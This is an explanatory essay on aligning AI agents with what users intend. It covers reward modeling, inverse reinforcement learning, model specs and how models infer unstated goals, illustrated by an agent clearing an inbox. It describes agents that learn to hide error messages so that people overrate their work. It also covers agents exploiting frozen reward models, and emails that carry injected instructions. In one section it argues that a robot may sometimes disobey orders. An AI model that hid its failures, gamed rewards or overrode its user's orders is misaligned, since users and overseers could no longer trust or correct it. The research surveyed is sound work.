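The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. For example, the user has left the letter from the doctor's office unanswered for a month. This fits both a user who wants to reply but keeps putting it off and a user who doesn't want to see the doctor and is acting sensibly.

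Without any assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that would fit anybody's behavior perfectly:

- The person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person always does the opposite of what they want, and wants the opposite of what they do.
- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward.

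Scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule these three out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, the three are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strongly the person procrastinates, and over what. They argued, but did not prove, that realistic explanations are longer, citing the variety of human biases and the disagreements about rationality between cultures and even within one person. They did show that reversing both the planner and the reward function yields an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

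People nevertheless judge each other's goals and failings all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. This weakens the 2018 argument, because people's success at reading intentions is no evidence that a machine can do the same unless the machine starts with similar assumptions. Language models may well acquire them, because human writing is full of people calling each other lazy, stubborn or brave, but a developer who relies on this is still assuming that those judgments are trustworthy.

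Leike and colleagues cited both of these problems as reasons to doubt inverse reinforcement learning. Whether their own method escapes them is less clear, because a user's choice between two results is also a piece of behavior. Let $\beta$ stand for how reliably the user picks the result with the higher score:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta\,(r(B) - r(A))}}.$$

Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the same choices fit both a user who wants the messages answered and picks the better result, and a user who wants them ignored and picks the worse one. Assuming that the user is trying to pick the better result rules out the second explanation. This is a safe normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

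Reward modeling therefore avoids the worst of the problem. It has to assume that people can judge results, while inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how well they plan and act, which is much harder to get right. But reward modeling cannot correct for systematic misjudgment. If this user rates an empty screen too highly, the reward model will learn that the user wants an empty screen, and further feedback from the same user will reinforce the error.

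### What unlimited feedback would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed what a learner could infer from infinite data if a person compared every possible pair of stretches of behavior and chose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the person picks A over B 73 percent of the time, for example, A's total reward is one point higher than B's. Together, these differences determine the reward for every step that is possible in that environment, and the learner could then compute the best policy. This supports the 2018 paper's first assumption, because comparisons can in principle provide enough information to learn the reward.

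The result depends on the person making mistakes. Someone who never made any would pick A over B every time, whether A was better by one point or by a hundred, and so would reveal only the order of the outcomes. The order is often not enough to choose an action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the inbox agent could reply to a complaint itself, with a 90 percent chance of pleasing the customer, worth 1 point, and a 10 percent chance of giving offense. Leaving the complaint for the user is worth 0. If giving offense is worth −5, replying is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on average, so the agent should reply. If giving offense is worth −20, replying is worth $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$ on average, so the agent should leave the complaint for the user. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

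Real people's mistakes do not follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, depart from it by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Skalse and colleagues expect such mismatches between the assumed and real processes to be common, but their results do not cover them.

Their guarantee is also limited to the environment where the learning took place. Suppose the reward model learned from a mailbox that keeps deleted messages for thirty days, and the agent then moves to one that erases them at once. Permanent loss could not occur during training, so no comparison involved it, and the reward the model assigns to it depends on how the network happens to generalize. Demonstrations are even less informative. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one can place no constraint at all on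 the learned reward for taking that action there.

### When the user sees only part of the result

The guarantee also assumes that the person sees everything that happened. A user who glances at the mailbox on Monday sees that forty messages are gone, but not whether the agent answered them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what reward modeling teaches an agent in this situation. In its model, the person forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses based on it.

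Suppose the user believes that the agent has answered 90 percent of the messages that disappear. A result with four units gone from view then looks as though it contains 3.6 answered units, and one with three units gone looks as though it contains 2.7. The user cannot tell A from C, and the probability that they pick C over B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{2.7 - 3.6}} \approx 0.71.$$

If they had seen that the messages in C were unread, it would have been 0.05. The user's intention has not changed and they have reasoned correctly, but the feedback now rewards archiving messages unread.

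Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent raises the person's estimate of its work above the true value in order to score better. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to keep the person from underestimating it. An inbox agent might write a full account of each reply, so that the user has to spend Sunday evening reading forty of them. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends the whole hour with an advisor describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that training on this feedback leads to at least one of the two failures if the same events always look the same to the person and the policies that look best are not actually the best ones.

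Their simulations used an agent that installs software while a simulated person reads the log. The agent could hide the error message from a failed installation, and it learned to do so if the person wasn't suspicious enough of a log without errors. In another task, a successful installation logged nothing by default. If the person was too suspicious of an empty log, the agent learned to print long reports that the person didn't want to read.

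An obvious remedy is to tell the reward model what the person could see and what they believed. Lang and colleagues showed that this sometimes recovers the true rewards and sometimes can't. Let $x$ be the value of an answered unit and $y$ the value of a unit archived unread. If the user can't tell them apart and believes that 90 percent are answered, the feedback reveals only the average value of a unit that disappears. For a user who cares only about answers, so that $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, that average is

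$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9.$$

But $x = 0$ and $y = 9$ give the same average. Someone who wants every message archived unread would have these values and give identical feedback. Lang and colleagues say that such ambiguity reflects "genuine missing information about the intentions of the human". No learning algorithm could recover the intention from this feedback without a further assumption.

Adding the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary reward modeling failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing those beliefs, which differ from person to person, but small errors about them cause only small errors in the rewards if no ambiguity remains. It may be simpler to let the user see more. For example, checking the sent folder for a random sample of messages would reveal the difference between A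 and C. This is easy with an inbox but takes far more effort when an agent's work runs to thousands of lines of code, as agents' work now more often does.

### Game scores in place of a user's intention

The experiments behind the 2018 agenda tested how well reward models learn from real and simulated feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the built-in rewards. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the built-in rewards. With 5,500 comparisons from people, agents made substantial progress on most of the games, though they often did worse than agents trained on the built-in rewards. A typical comparison took a person three to five seconds.

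A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert player. Comparisons alone are a slow way to communicate, and the researchers estimated that they provide a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The experiments used nine Atari games and up to 6,800 comparisons per run, which would take a person about nine hours at the researchers' estimated rate of 750 an hour. The combination outperformed imitation of the demonstrations in seven games and reached superhuman scores in two.

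They also tested what happens when feedback stops, by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those whose reward model had kept learning alongside them. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong, where an agent trained only on early feedback sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its volleys repeated endlessly.

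Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, which supports having a person continue to give feedback during training. The result also shows that a reward model can be good enough to train one agent but not the next. The first agent's mistakes had shaped the feedback, and the new agent made different ones.

In both papers, the game's score stood in for the user's intention. In many of the 2017 runs and most of the 2018 runs, no person gave feedback. Instead, a program called a synthetic oracle compared two clips and chose the one that had earned more points. The researchers then judged the trained agents by the same score. Leike and colleagues recommended this procedure, which is a sensible way to test a learning algorithm because it is fast and provides a right answer to check against. But the oracle experiments show only that a reward model can recover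 a rule that already exists, covers every situation and never contradicts itself, and people's intentions may have none of these properties.

Even the human feedback was partly secondhand, because the contractors who compared clips in 2017 applied an intention that the researchers had already formed and put into words. The contractors worked from a written guide to each task. For the game BeamRider, the researchers told them to "shoot enemy ships (good), and don't get shot (very bad)".

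The results are more revealing where people's feedback differed from the game score. In 2018, human feedback worked about as well as the oracle in most games, better in one, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

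Measured by the score, these were failures to learn the goal, but if the annotator is the user, the right standard is what the annotator wanted. The annotator presumably did not want a character that stood still. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to the annotator trying to shape the agent's behavior by rewarding steps that seemed likely to lead to progress. The reward model was trained on this feedback as if those steps were the goal itself. Labeling mistakes also contributed, since between 5 and 10 percent of the human labels were wrong and Montezuma's Revenge is especially sensitive to such errors.

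Leike and colleagues recognized this difficulty. People often give rewards that depend on how well the agent is currently doing, as a teacher praises a beginner for work that would be ordinary from an expert. An algorithm would have to learn how people give feedback before it could interpret it, but learning this would itself require interpreting feedback. They suggested starting with forms of feedback that are already well understood and building up from there.

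The oracle's feedback showed which of two clips was worth more, but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points would lose to one worth 11 as often as to one worth 100. This limitation matches what Skalse and colleagues later proved about choices without mistakes. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model failed to capture how much more bringing all the divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

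These experiments came closest to the 2018 question in the three tasks without a score: doing a backflip, driving level with other cars in Enduro, and moving forward on one leg. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for these themselves, so the people with the intention also judged the outcome, as the user does in the 2018 agenda. The videos show that the agents learned the tasks, though the Enduro agent had trouble when the background changed. This is evidence that feedback can convey an intention that nobody has written as a reward function. But anyone can recognize a backflip in a two-second clip, and each of the three goals is easy to state in a sentence.

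### Benchmarks for today's reward models

Researchers now test language models' reward models on answers that people or other models have already ranked. The best-known test, RewardBench, counts how often a reward model scores the preferred of two answers higher in conversation, reasoning and safety tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central question as whether a reward model represents the intended criterion or only "a convenient correlate of it".

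A reward model can score well on such a test while using the wrong criterion. If a benchmark for inbox agents contained only pairs like A and B, a reward model that counted answers and one that counted disappearances would both get every pair right. The test has to include pairs like B and C, which are ranked differently under the intended criterion and its correlate. Some newer benchmarks are designed to address this problem. Long-form RewardBench checks whether the length of an answer affects the reward model's scores. Personalized RewardBench uses answers of similar overall quality and checks whether the reward model follows a particular user's standards. This comes closest to the 2018 definition, although it again substitutes a written list of standards for the user. Another benchmark, PPE, checks whether a reward model's scores on such tests predict how well a language model performs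 after being trained with that reward model.

Other researchers still try to learn from what users write. *WildReward* (2026) describes a way to train reward models on ordinary conversations by grading each user's next message for signs of satisfaction. A message that builds on the answer with evident enthusiasm gets a 4 out of 5. Many messages give no such sign. "Okay, next question" could come from someone who got what they wanted or from someone who has given up. In unclear cases, the instructions allow the labeler to judge the answer instead, giving it a 4 if it is objectively good or a 1 if it is poor. This may often be a fair guess at what the user wanted, but it relies on the labeler's standards rather than evidence from the user. Even a clear sign of satisfaction shows that the user approved of the answer, not necessarily that they got what they intended ("How intentions differ from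 preferences").

### Agents that stay uncertain and ask

In the approaches so far, the agent maximizes a single best estimate of the reward, as if it were certain. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent remains uncertain about the reward. The user and agent play a game in which only the user observes the reward function, so the agent treats the user's actions as evidence about it. Both have to balance communicating the goal against doing the task.

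Such an agent has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the user wants old newsletters deleted. Deleting them earns 1 point if this is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, keeping them scores 0, and interrupting the user loses 0.2.

| Option | Expected value at 80% | Expected value at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete without asking** | −1.2 | 0.89 |
| **Keep** | 0 | 0 |
| **Ask, then do what the user says** | 0.6 | 0.79 |

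When the agent is 80 percent sure, it should ask. If it acted on its best guess instead, it would value deletion at 1 point and go ahead. At 99 percent, asking is no longer worth the interruption. An agent that is wrongly 99 percent sure will therefore delete the newsletters without asking, so the benefit depends on well-calibrated confidence.

Leike and colleagues made a related objection. The agent has to start with a probability for each reward function the user might have, and they argued that choosing these probabilities merely replaces the problem of choosing a reward function. An agent that assigns zero probability to the user treasuring a particular newsletter will never ask about it. They also considered the best solution to the game unrealistic, because it prescribes the user's behavior as well as the agent's, and users will not behave as prescribed.

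The user's answers also need interpreting, so asking does not remove the problems of misjudgment and limited views. If the agent asks "Are you happy with the inbox?" and the user sees only an empty screen, the reply will not distinguish A from C. Asking helps most when the agent knows what the user cannot see and mentions it: "I archived forty messages without reading them. Is that all right?" Lang and colleagues propose letting people question an agent about the facts that matter to them, but this requires a reliable way to find out what the agent knows, which they regard as unsolved.

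The two approaches overlap. Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of the cooperative game in which the person can only state preferences. A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty and use it to decide what to ask. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by training several reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement from it either. Both experiments used small networks playing games, so they provide little evidence about language models, which can express uncertainty in words.

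Leike and colleagues did take one lesson from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, that much of the alignment problem lies in finding efficient ways for users to communicate. Someone who wants coffee every morning at eight could make it themselves for several days while a machine watches, or compare pairs of clips of a robot in a kitchen, but asking for it is far easier. One sentence can convey what would take hundreds of comparisons, if the agent understands what the speaker means by it ("How intentions differ from instructions").

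## How intentions differ from instructions

Developers could align an agent with a user's words, the intention behind them, or something else about the user. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, which the table illustrates with the instruction "Clear the inbox by Monday".

| Target | The agent does... | With the inbox, it might... |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | what the user tells it to do | delete everything |
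| **Expressed intentions** | what the user intends it to do | leave the user no email to deal with on Monday |
| **Revealed preferences** | what the user's behavior shows they prefer | ignore the doctor's letter, as the user has for a month |
| **Informed preferences** | what the user would want if rational and informed | answer the letter, if the user would want that once they knew what it was about |
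| **Interests** | what is objectively best for the user | get the user to reply to the doctor |
| **Values** | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | spare a colleague forty forwarded messages |

Gabriel cites the 2018 paper for the second target, "expressed intentions", which excludes intentions that users keep to themselves. In the 2018 paper, users also have to communicate their intentions, but they can do so without giving instructions, for example by picking the better of two results.

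### From the words to what the speaker means

According to Gabriel, technical researchers largely agree that agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. The usual warning is the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Gabriel, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that Midas got what he asked for, not what he really wanted. The myth is a slightly awkward example of literalism because Midas may have meant every word. If he forgot about food, the god who granted the wish understood him correctly, and his plan was at fault. The instruction "clear the inbox" is a clearer example, since hardly anyone who says it means "delete everything".

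The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that to mean something by a remark is to intend it to affect the listener, partly through the listener's recognizing that intention. On this view, understanding an instruction involves recognizing an intention. In lectures in 1967, Grice described how listeners work out what a speaker means. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, and so is saying something relevant and about as informative as they need. Then they infer what the speaker must have meant for that assumption to be true. Grice applied the same standard to actions. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

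A cooperative reader can infer much of what a user means by asking an AI to clear an inbox over the weekend. The user probably doesn't want every message deleted, since that wouldn't take a weekend and "delete everything" would have been just as short and much clearer. By convention, clearing an inbox means dealing with the messages. The user's purpose is to start the week with no email left to deal with, which is also a reason not to send forty questions that will bring forty answers on Monday morning. Gabriel thinks that an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction to make such inferences reliably, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

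An agent can understand an instruction perfectly and still defeat the intention behind it. Suppose the user writes, "Tell Sam the meeting is at ten," unaware that it has moved to nine. The user means exactly what the words say but wants Sam to arrive on time, and an agent that passes on the message will make Sam an hour late. To prevent this, the agent has to know the new time and why the user wanted to send the message, and a better grasp of language would not give it that information.

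### Instructions in the 2018 paper

Leike and colleagues used the sentence "I would like you to make me coffee every morning at 8am" to show how much easier it is to ask for coffee than to demonstrate making it. Taken literally, the sentence only reports a wish, and the listener has to recognize it as a request. It also doesn't say how strong the coffee should be or what to do when the user is away. A robot that kept making coffee while the user was away for a week would be following the instruction without doing what the user intended.

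*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that the learned reward could depend on the user's instruction, instead of having agents simply obey it. An ordinary reward model gives behavior $b$ a score $r(b)$, while one conditioned on language gives it a score $r(b, x)$, where $x$ is the instruction. Filing all the newsletters could then score high for "clear the inbox" and low for "leave the newsletters where I can see them". The instruction would label the current task, so one agent could pursue many goals in the same environment. Bahdanau, Leike and colleagues had tried a version of this earlier in 2018 in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

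In this design, the instruction selects the task, but the model learns from feedback what the instruction calls for. It can learn that "clear" does not mean "delete", as long as someone has given feedback on a similar enough case.

Leike and colleagues also saw a security advantage in language instructions, which they described as a "separate privileged channel" that should be easier to protect and harder to fake than instructions the agent receives through its observations. An inbox agent, for example, reads many sentences that look like orders, and "Forward this invoice today" may come from the user's boss or from a thief. Skill at reading intentions would not solve this problem, because the agent might understand the thief's intention perfectly and still not know whose intention counts. Today's language models usually receive the user's request and the thief's email in one long text, separated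 by markers. They have to learn to respect that boundary, which attackers try to blur.

### Explicit and implicit intentions

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022 from GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text, not to carry out requests. They counted instructions as explicit intentions and standards such as truthfulness as implicit ones. Some customers conveyed a task without any instruction. Rather than ask for a story about a wise frog, a customer might supply two frog stories and leave the model to write a third, or give only the opening of one.

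Some of the implicit intentions, such as avoiding bias, were OpenAI's standards and not necessarily the user's. Labelers were also told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer could therefore do well at one stage and badly at the other, even though the user's intention was the same.

InstructGPT could also follow an instruction too readily. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered as if the premise were true. A person would have realized that the question was a joke, a test or a mistake.

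### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies now publish long documents on how their models should treat requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets the goal of models that are useful, safe and "aligned with the needs of users and developers". Because these goals can conflict, OpenAI gives its models a chain of command. Since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the levels of authority from highest to lowest have been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No one can override Root rules in a conversation, while guidelines are defaults that are easy to override. A model should follow every applicable instruction except those that conflict with a higher-level one. If the developer of the inbox agent forbids sending mail without approval and the user says "Answer everything tonight", the agent should draft replies without sending them.

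Even when instructions are ranked by priority, a model still has to interpret them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI tells models to prioritize both the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions. It also expects agents to fill in the details of incomplete requests while controlling side effects. In an example from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, a user asks for help cleaning up their desktop, and OpenAI recommends that the model ask a clarifying question.

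In September 2025 OpenAI compared an agent to a consultant, who works within a scope agreed with the client. The user's agreement may be explicit or implicit, and it covers the permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. Agents should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones, so an agent that is unsure what a request to "clear" messages means would do better to archive them than to delete them.

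A month later, OpenAI clarified that a tool's output can sometimes carry implicit authority, if treating it that way fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. If the user says, "Do what's on the list Maria sent me," the agent has to take instructions from an email. A privileged channel therefore cannot be completely closed to other sources, because the user may use it to authorize them. The update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem InstructGPT had in the socks example.

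Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. He described its chain of command as deontological, meaning that it works by rules and not by weighing consequences. He thought models have to follow the spirit of rules and respond to implicit requests, but that this carries risks. A model that may depart from a rule's wording to serve the rule's purpose can misjudge that purpose, and users can try to argue it into an exception.

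OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully behave as described. To measure this, OpenAI has released 596 test prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. Each prompt is a short conversation, so the tests provide less evidence about how an agent behaves when it works alone for a weekend.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content rewritten. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. A person who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Under the constitution, Claude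 should consider users' well-being too ("How intentions differ from interests").

Anthropic generally gives its own guidance the most weight, followed by that of operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and then that of users. The order is not strict, because operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, as a new employee would. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information rather than orders. Leike and colleagues wanted a privileged channel to protect this boundary between information and orders, but in Claude's case it depends on the model's judgment.

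### Whether models detect goals that a user left out

A user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan use this example in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), which studies whether language models can infer such unstated goals.

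They adopt a formal definition from earlier work by Mechergui and Sreedharan. Let $G$ be the set of facts that the user asks the agent to bring about, and $G^*$ the set that the user really wants. The request is misaligned if some sequence of actions leads to a state $s$ in which

$$G \subseteq s \quad \text{but} \quad G^* \not\subseteq s.$$

The agent could do everything the user asked and still leave out something the user wanted, as with the early rent payment and the emptied inbox.

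The experiments used 500 puzzles from five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks or directing a planetary rover. In each puzzle a simulated user had several goals, typically four or five, but the robot had received only about two. The language model's input was the robot's goals, the rules of the domain and the plan the user expected the robot to follow. The user had false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan would not work, but it contained clues to the user's goals. For instance, a plan that calibrates a rover's camera for a particular target suggests that the user wants a picture of it.

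In the first experiment, the model had to name all the user's goals directly. In the second, it first wrote questions, and another language model that knew all the goals answered them on the user's behalf. An answer counted as completely correct only if it listed every goal and nothing extra. Two of the four models tested, Llama and Mistral, often failed to finish, so the main results come from Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers when the final request used the same wording in both experiments.

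| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| **Childsnack** | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| **Driverlog** | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| **Rovers** | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| **Satellite** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot with the blocks but made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. One reason is that the models began to attribute goals to the user that the user didn't have. The share of answers with at least one invented goal rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. For an agent with access to someone's mail, an invented goal could be worse than a missed one, because the agent might act on it.

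The stand-in for the user was also unreliable. It sometimes listed the goals, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. Sikes and Sreedharan report that no model asked a question in the first experiment, but they had prompted the models to give a final answer, so this is weak evidence about what models do in ordinary conversation.

A larger limitation is that a program randomly chose which goals to hide. Wanting one block stacked doesn't make a user likely to want a different block held in the air. People rely on such connections between goals when they interpret requests. For example, they infer that someone who wants the rent paid does not want overdraft fees. The puzzles lacked most of the convention and purpose that Grice's kind of reasoning depends on. The models were also far smaller than the best ones of late 2026. The study shows that asking a question is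 not enough if the agent cannot use the answer, but it does not show how well a leading model would handle the inbox.

### When disobeying an order serves the person better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied orders that are perfectly clear but sometimes mistaken. A person orders a robot to take a particular action, and the robot either does so or takes a different one. Both want the person to get as much reward as possible. The person knows how much reward each action brings, while the robot has to learn this from the orders. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes slips, with costly slips less likely than minor ones. If $r(a)$ is the reward from action $a$, the probability of ordering it is

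$$P(a) \propto e^{\,r(a)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ measures how error-prone the person is. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the person almost never errs, and when it is very large, the orders are nearly random.

For a simple version, suppose that the user tells the inbox agent each week either to file or to delete the newsletters. The user always prefers the same option but gives the wrong order one time in ten. The agent starts with no idea which option the user prefers. It receives two orders to file and then one to delete. The odds that the user prefers filing are now

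$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 9,$$

or 9 to 1. The agent should therefore treat the third order as a slip and file the newsletters. An agent that always obeys will be right 90 percent of the time, however long it works for this user, while one that learns from the orders will eventually be right almost every time.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes the best use of the orders it has seen never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. When the person makes more errors, the robot can gain more in the long run but takes longer to learn, because each order gives it less information about what the person wants.

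The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose the user ordered the third batch deleted because it came from a shop that had closed. An agent that tracks only filing and deleting, not who sent the newsletters, will dismiss this sensible order as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could end up doing worse than blindly obedient robots. Adding features that did not matter to the person made robots more obedient, and they still did better than blindly obedient ones.

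Milli and colleagues suggested a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether it would have followed the order if it had known only that order and chosen the preferences that best explained it. With a good model, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

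The result also assumes that the person knows what they want and that it does not change, an assumption that often fails for the reasons given in "Whether the user has a definite intention". It further assumes that the robot has no way to object. An agent that knows about Sam's meeting could write back, "It has moved to nine. Shall I tell Sam nine?" Asking would achieve most of what disobedience could, with much less risk. The case for disobedience is stronger when there is no time to ask, as when a child in a self-driving car accidentally switches it to manual.

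Leike and colleagues cited this work when they excluded the question of when an agent should disobey. The exclusion makes sense for orders the user fully intends, such as an order to harm someone. But an agent that tells Sam "nine" carries out the user's intention by disobeying the user's order. Such cases fall within the 2018 definition, so the agenda could not exclude disobedience entirely.

### Whether instructions are the safer target

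Guessing what people mean has gone wrong before. Milli and colleagues trace the idea of acting on a user's intent instead of their literal order to "Do What I Mean", a 1970 system by Warren Teitelman that corrected programmers' errors automatically. In a story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a programmer at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto typed a command to delete his backup files. He had none, so following the command literally would have deleted nothing. Instead, a feature of this kind treated the command as an order to delete all his files, and he lost about half a dozen before he could stop it.

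Instructions have advantages as a target. The user, the developer and an outside investigator can all read the same words and compare them with what the agent did. If the result is bad, the user can often see which words to change. An intention has to be inferred, and as Großmann warned, people can reconstruct it afterward to suit the outcome. An agent that acts on its guesses about intention is also harder to predict, since the same words may lead to different actions when its picture of the user changes.

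Almost no instruction is complete. Under the definition that Sikes and Sreedharan use, a request is safe only if every way of fulfilling it gives the user everything they want. One can write such a request for a few blocks on a table, but not for an inbox. "Clear the inbox without deleting anything" allows the agent to forward every message to a colleague. "Clear it without deleting anything important or bothering anyone" rules that out, but requires the agent to judge what is important and what would bother people. Even a literal reader has to decide whether "by Monday" includes Monday. An agent therefore cannot really handle a task this broad by following the words alone.

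An agent can still treat intentions and instructions differently by using the user's intention to choose among the actions the instruction permits, and asking before doing anything the instruction does not cover. If the user has said to delete nothing, the agent leaves even obvious junk in place until the user agrees to an exception. Asking takes time and can annoy the user, and it works only if the user is available to answer. But at Xerox, asking the user once before widening the command would have saved the files.

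## How intentions differ from preferences

A user who picks the better of two results instead of giving an instruction shows a preference. The 2018 definition, however, refers to the user's intentions. Leike and colleagues hoped to learn intentions partly from preferences, but they used the word "preferences" for three different things.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" uses the word "preferences" in three ways. In its survey of feedback, preferences are choices between two stretches of an agent's behavior, which are evidence of what the user intends. In its criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, preferences are something in the user's mind. It argues that people are often unaware of some of their preferences and may find it easier to reveal them by choosing, and it cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed studying consumers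 through what they choose to buy. This passage treats the user's reward function as a record of preferences, although elsewhere in the paper the reward model captures intentions. In the name "preference payload", the word refers to what the paper excludes, such as the question of whose preferences count.

At the end of the paper, Leike and colleagues present learning only the user's intentions for the task at hand as an alternative to "attempting to learn the entire preference payload". "Payload" here seems to mean the preferences themselves, not only the questions about them.

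Limiting the target to what the user intends for a particular task avoids the need for a complete ranking of what the user cares about, which would have to weigh a clear inbox against a friend's goodwill and next year's vacation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people often can't compare such different goods, but usually can within a narrow task. Someone planning a trip, for instance, knows roughly how much added comfort would justify an extra hour of travel. Within such a task, it is reasonable to give each result a single score, and a badly learned score does limited damage if the agent's ability to act is also limited.

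Reward modeling keeps to the task at hand only if the task stays narrow and the user judges nothing else. When an agent clears an inbox, for example, nothing in the procedure stops the user from picking a result because of a joke in one of the replies. The agent may also need to know preferences from outside the task. The same user would object to replies sent at three in the morning because they care about a colleague's sleep. Gabriel adds that an intention can refer to preferences directly, as when someone tells an agent to do what is best for everyone. For an agent that runs a company, the task involves much of what the user cares about, so the agent has to learn most of the preferences that a narrower task would let it ignore.

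### Ranking and committing

Someone who prefers $A$ to $B$, written $A \succ B$, ranks $A$ above $B$ but need not do anything about either. An intention, by contrast, involves a commitment to bringing about an aim. If intentions are parts of plans, as Bratman holds, a rational person's aim must fit their other plans, and they must believe it is possible, though they can doubt that they will succeed.

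Preferences don't have to be compatible with each other or possible to satisfy. People can want things they know they can't have together, like the basketball game and the finished paper in Bratman's example. A user can also wish that a difficult client had never written, but can't intend to change the past.

A person can prefer something without intending to do it. Suppose this user would sincerely rather quit their job than answer that client again, but has a mortgage and no plan to leave. An agent that sent a letter of resignation would satisfy the preference but wreck the user's plans.

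An intention can go against a present preference. For example, a user might decide on Friday to answer a letter from the doctor's office on Sunday evening, and tell the agent to hide newsletters until they have done so. On Sunday evening they still plan to answer the letter, but they would rather read the newsletters. An agent that follows the intention keeps the newsletters hidden, while one that follows the present preference shows them. An economist who defines preferences by choices would say that if the user answers the letter, they preferred to answer it. On that definition nobody can act against a preference, so it can't describe the user's conflict.

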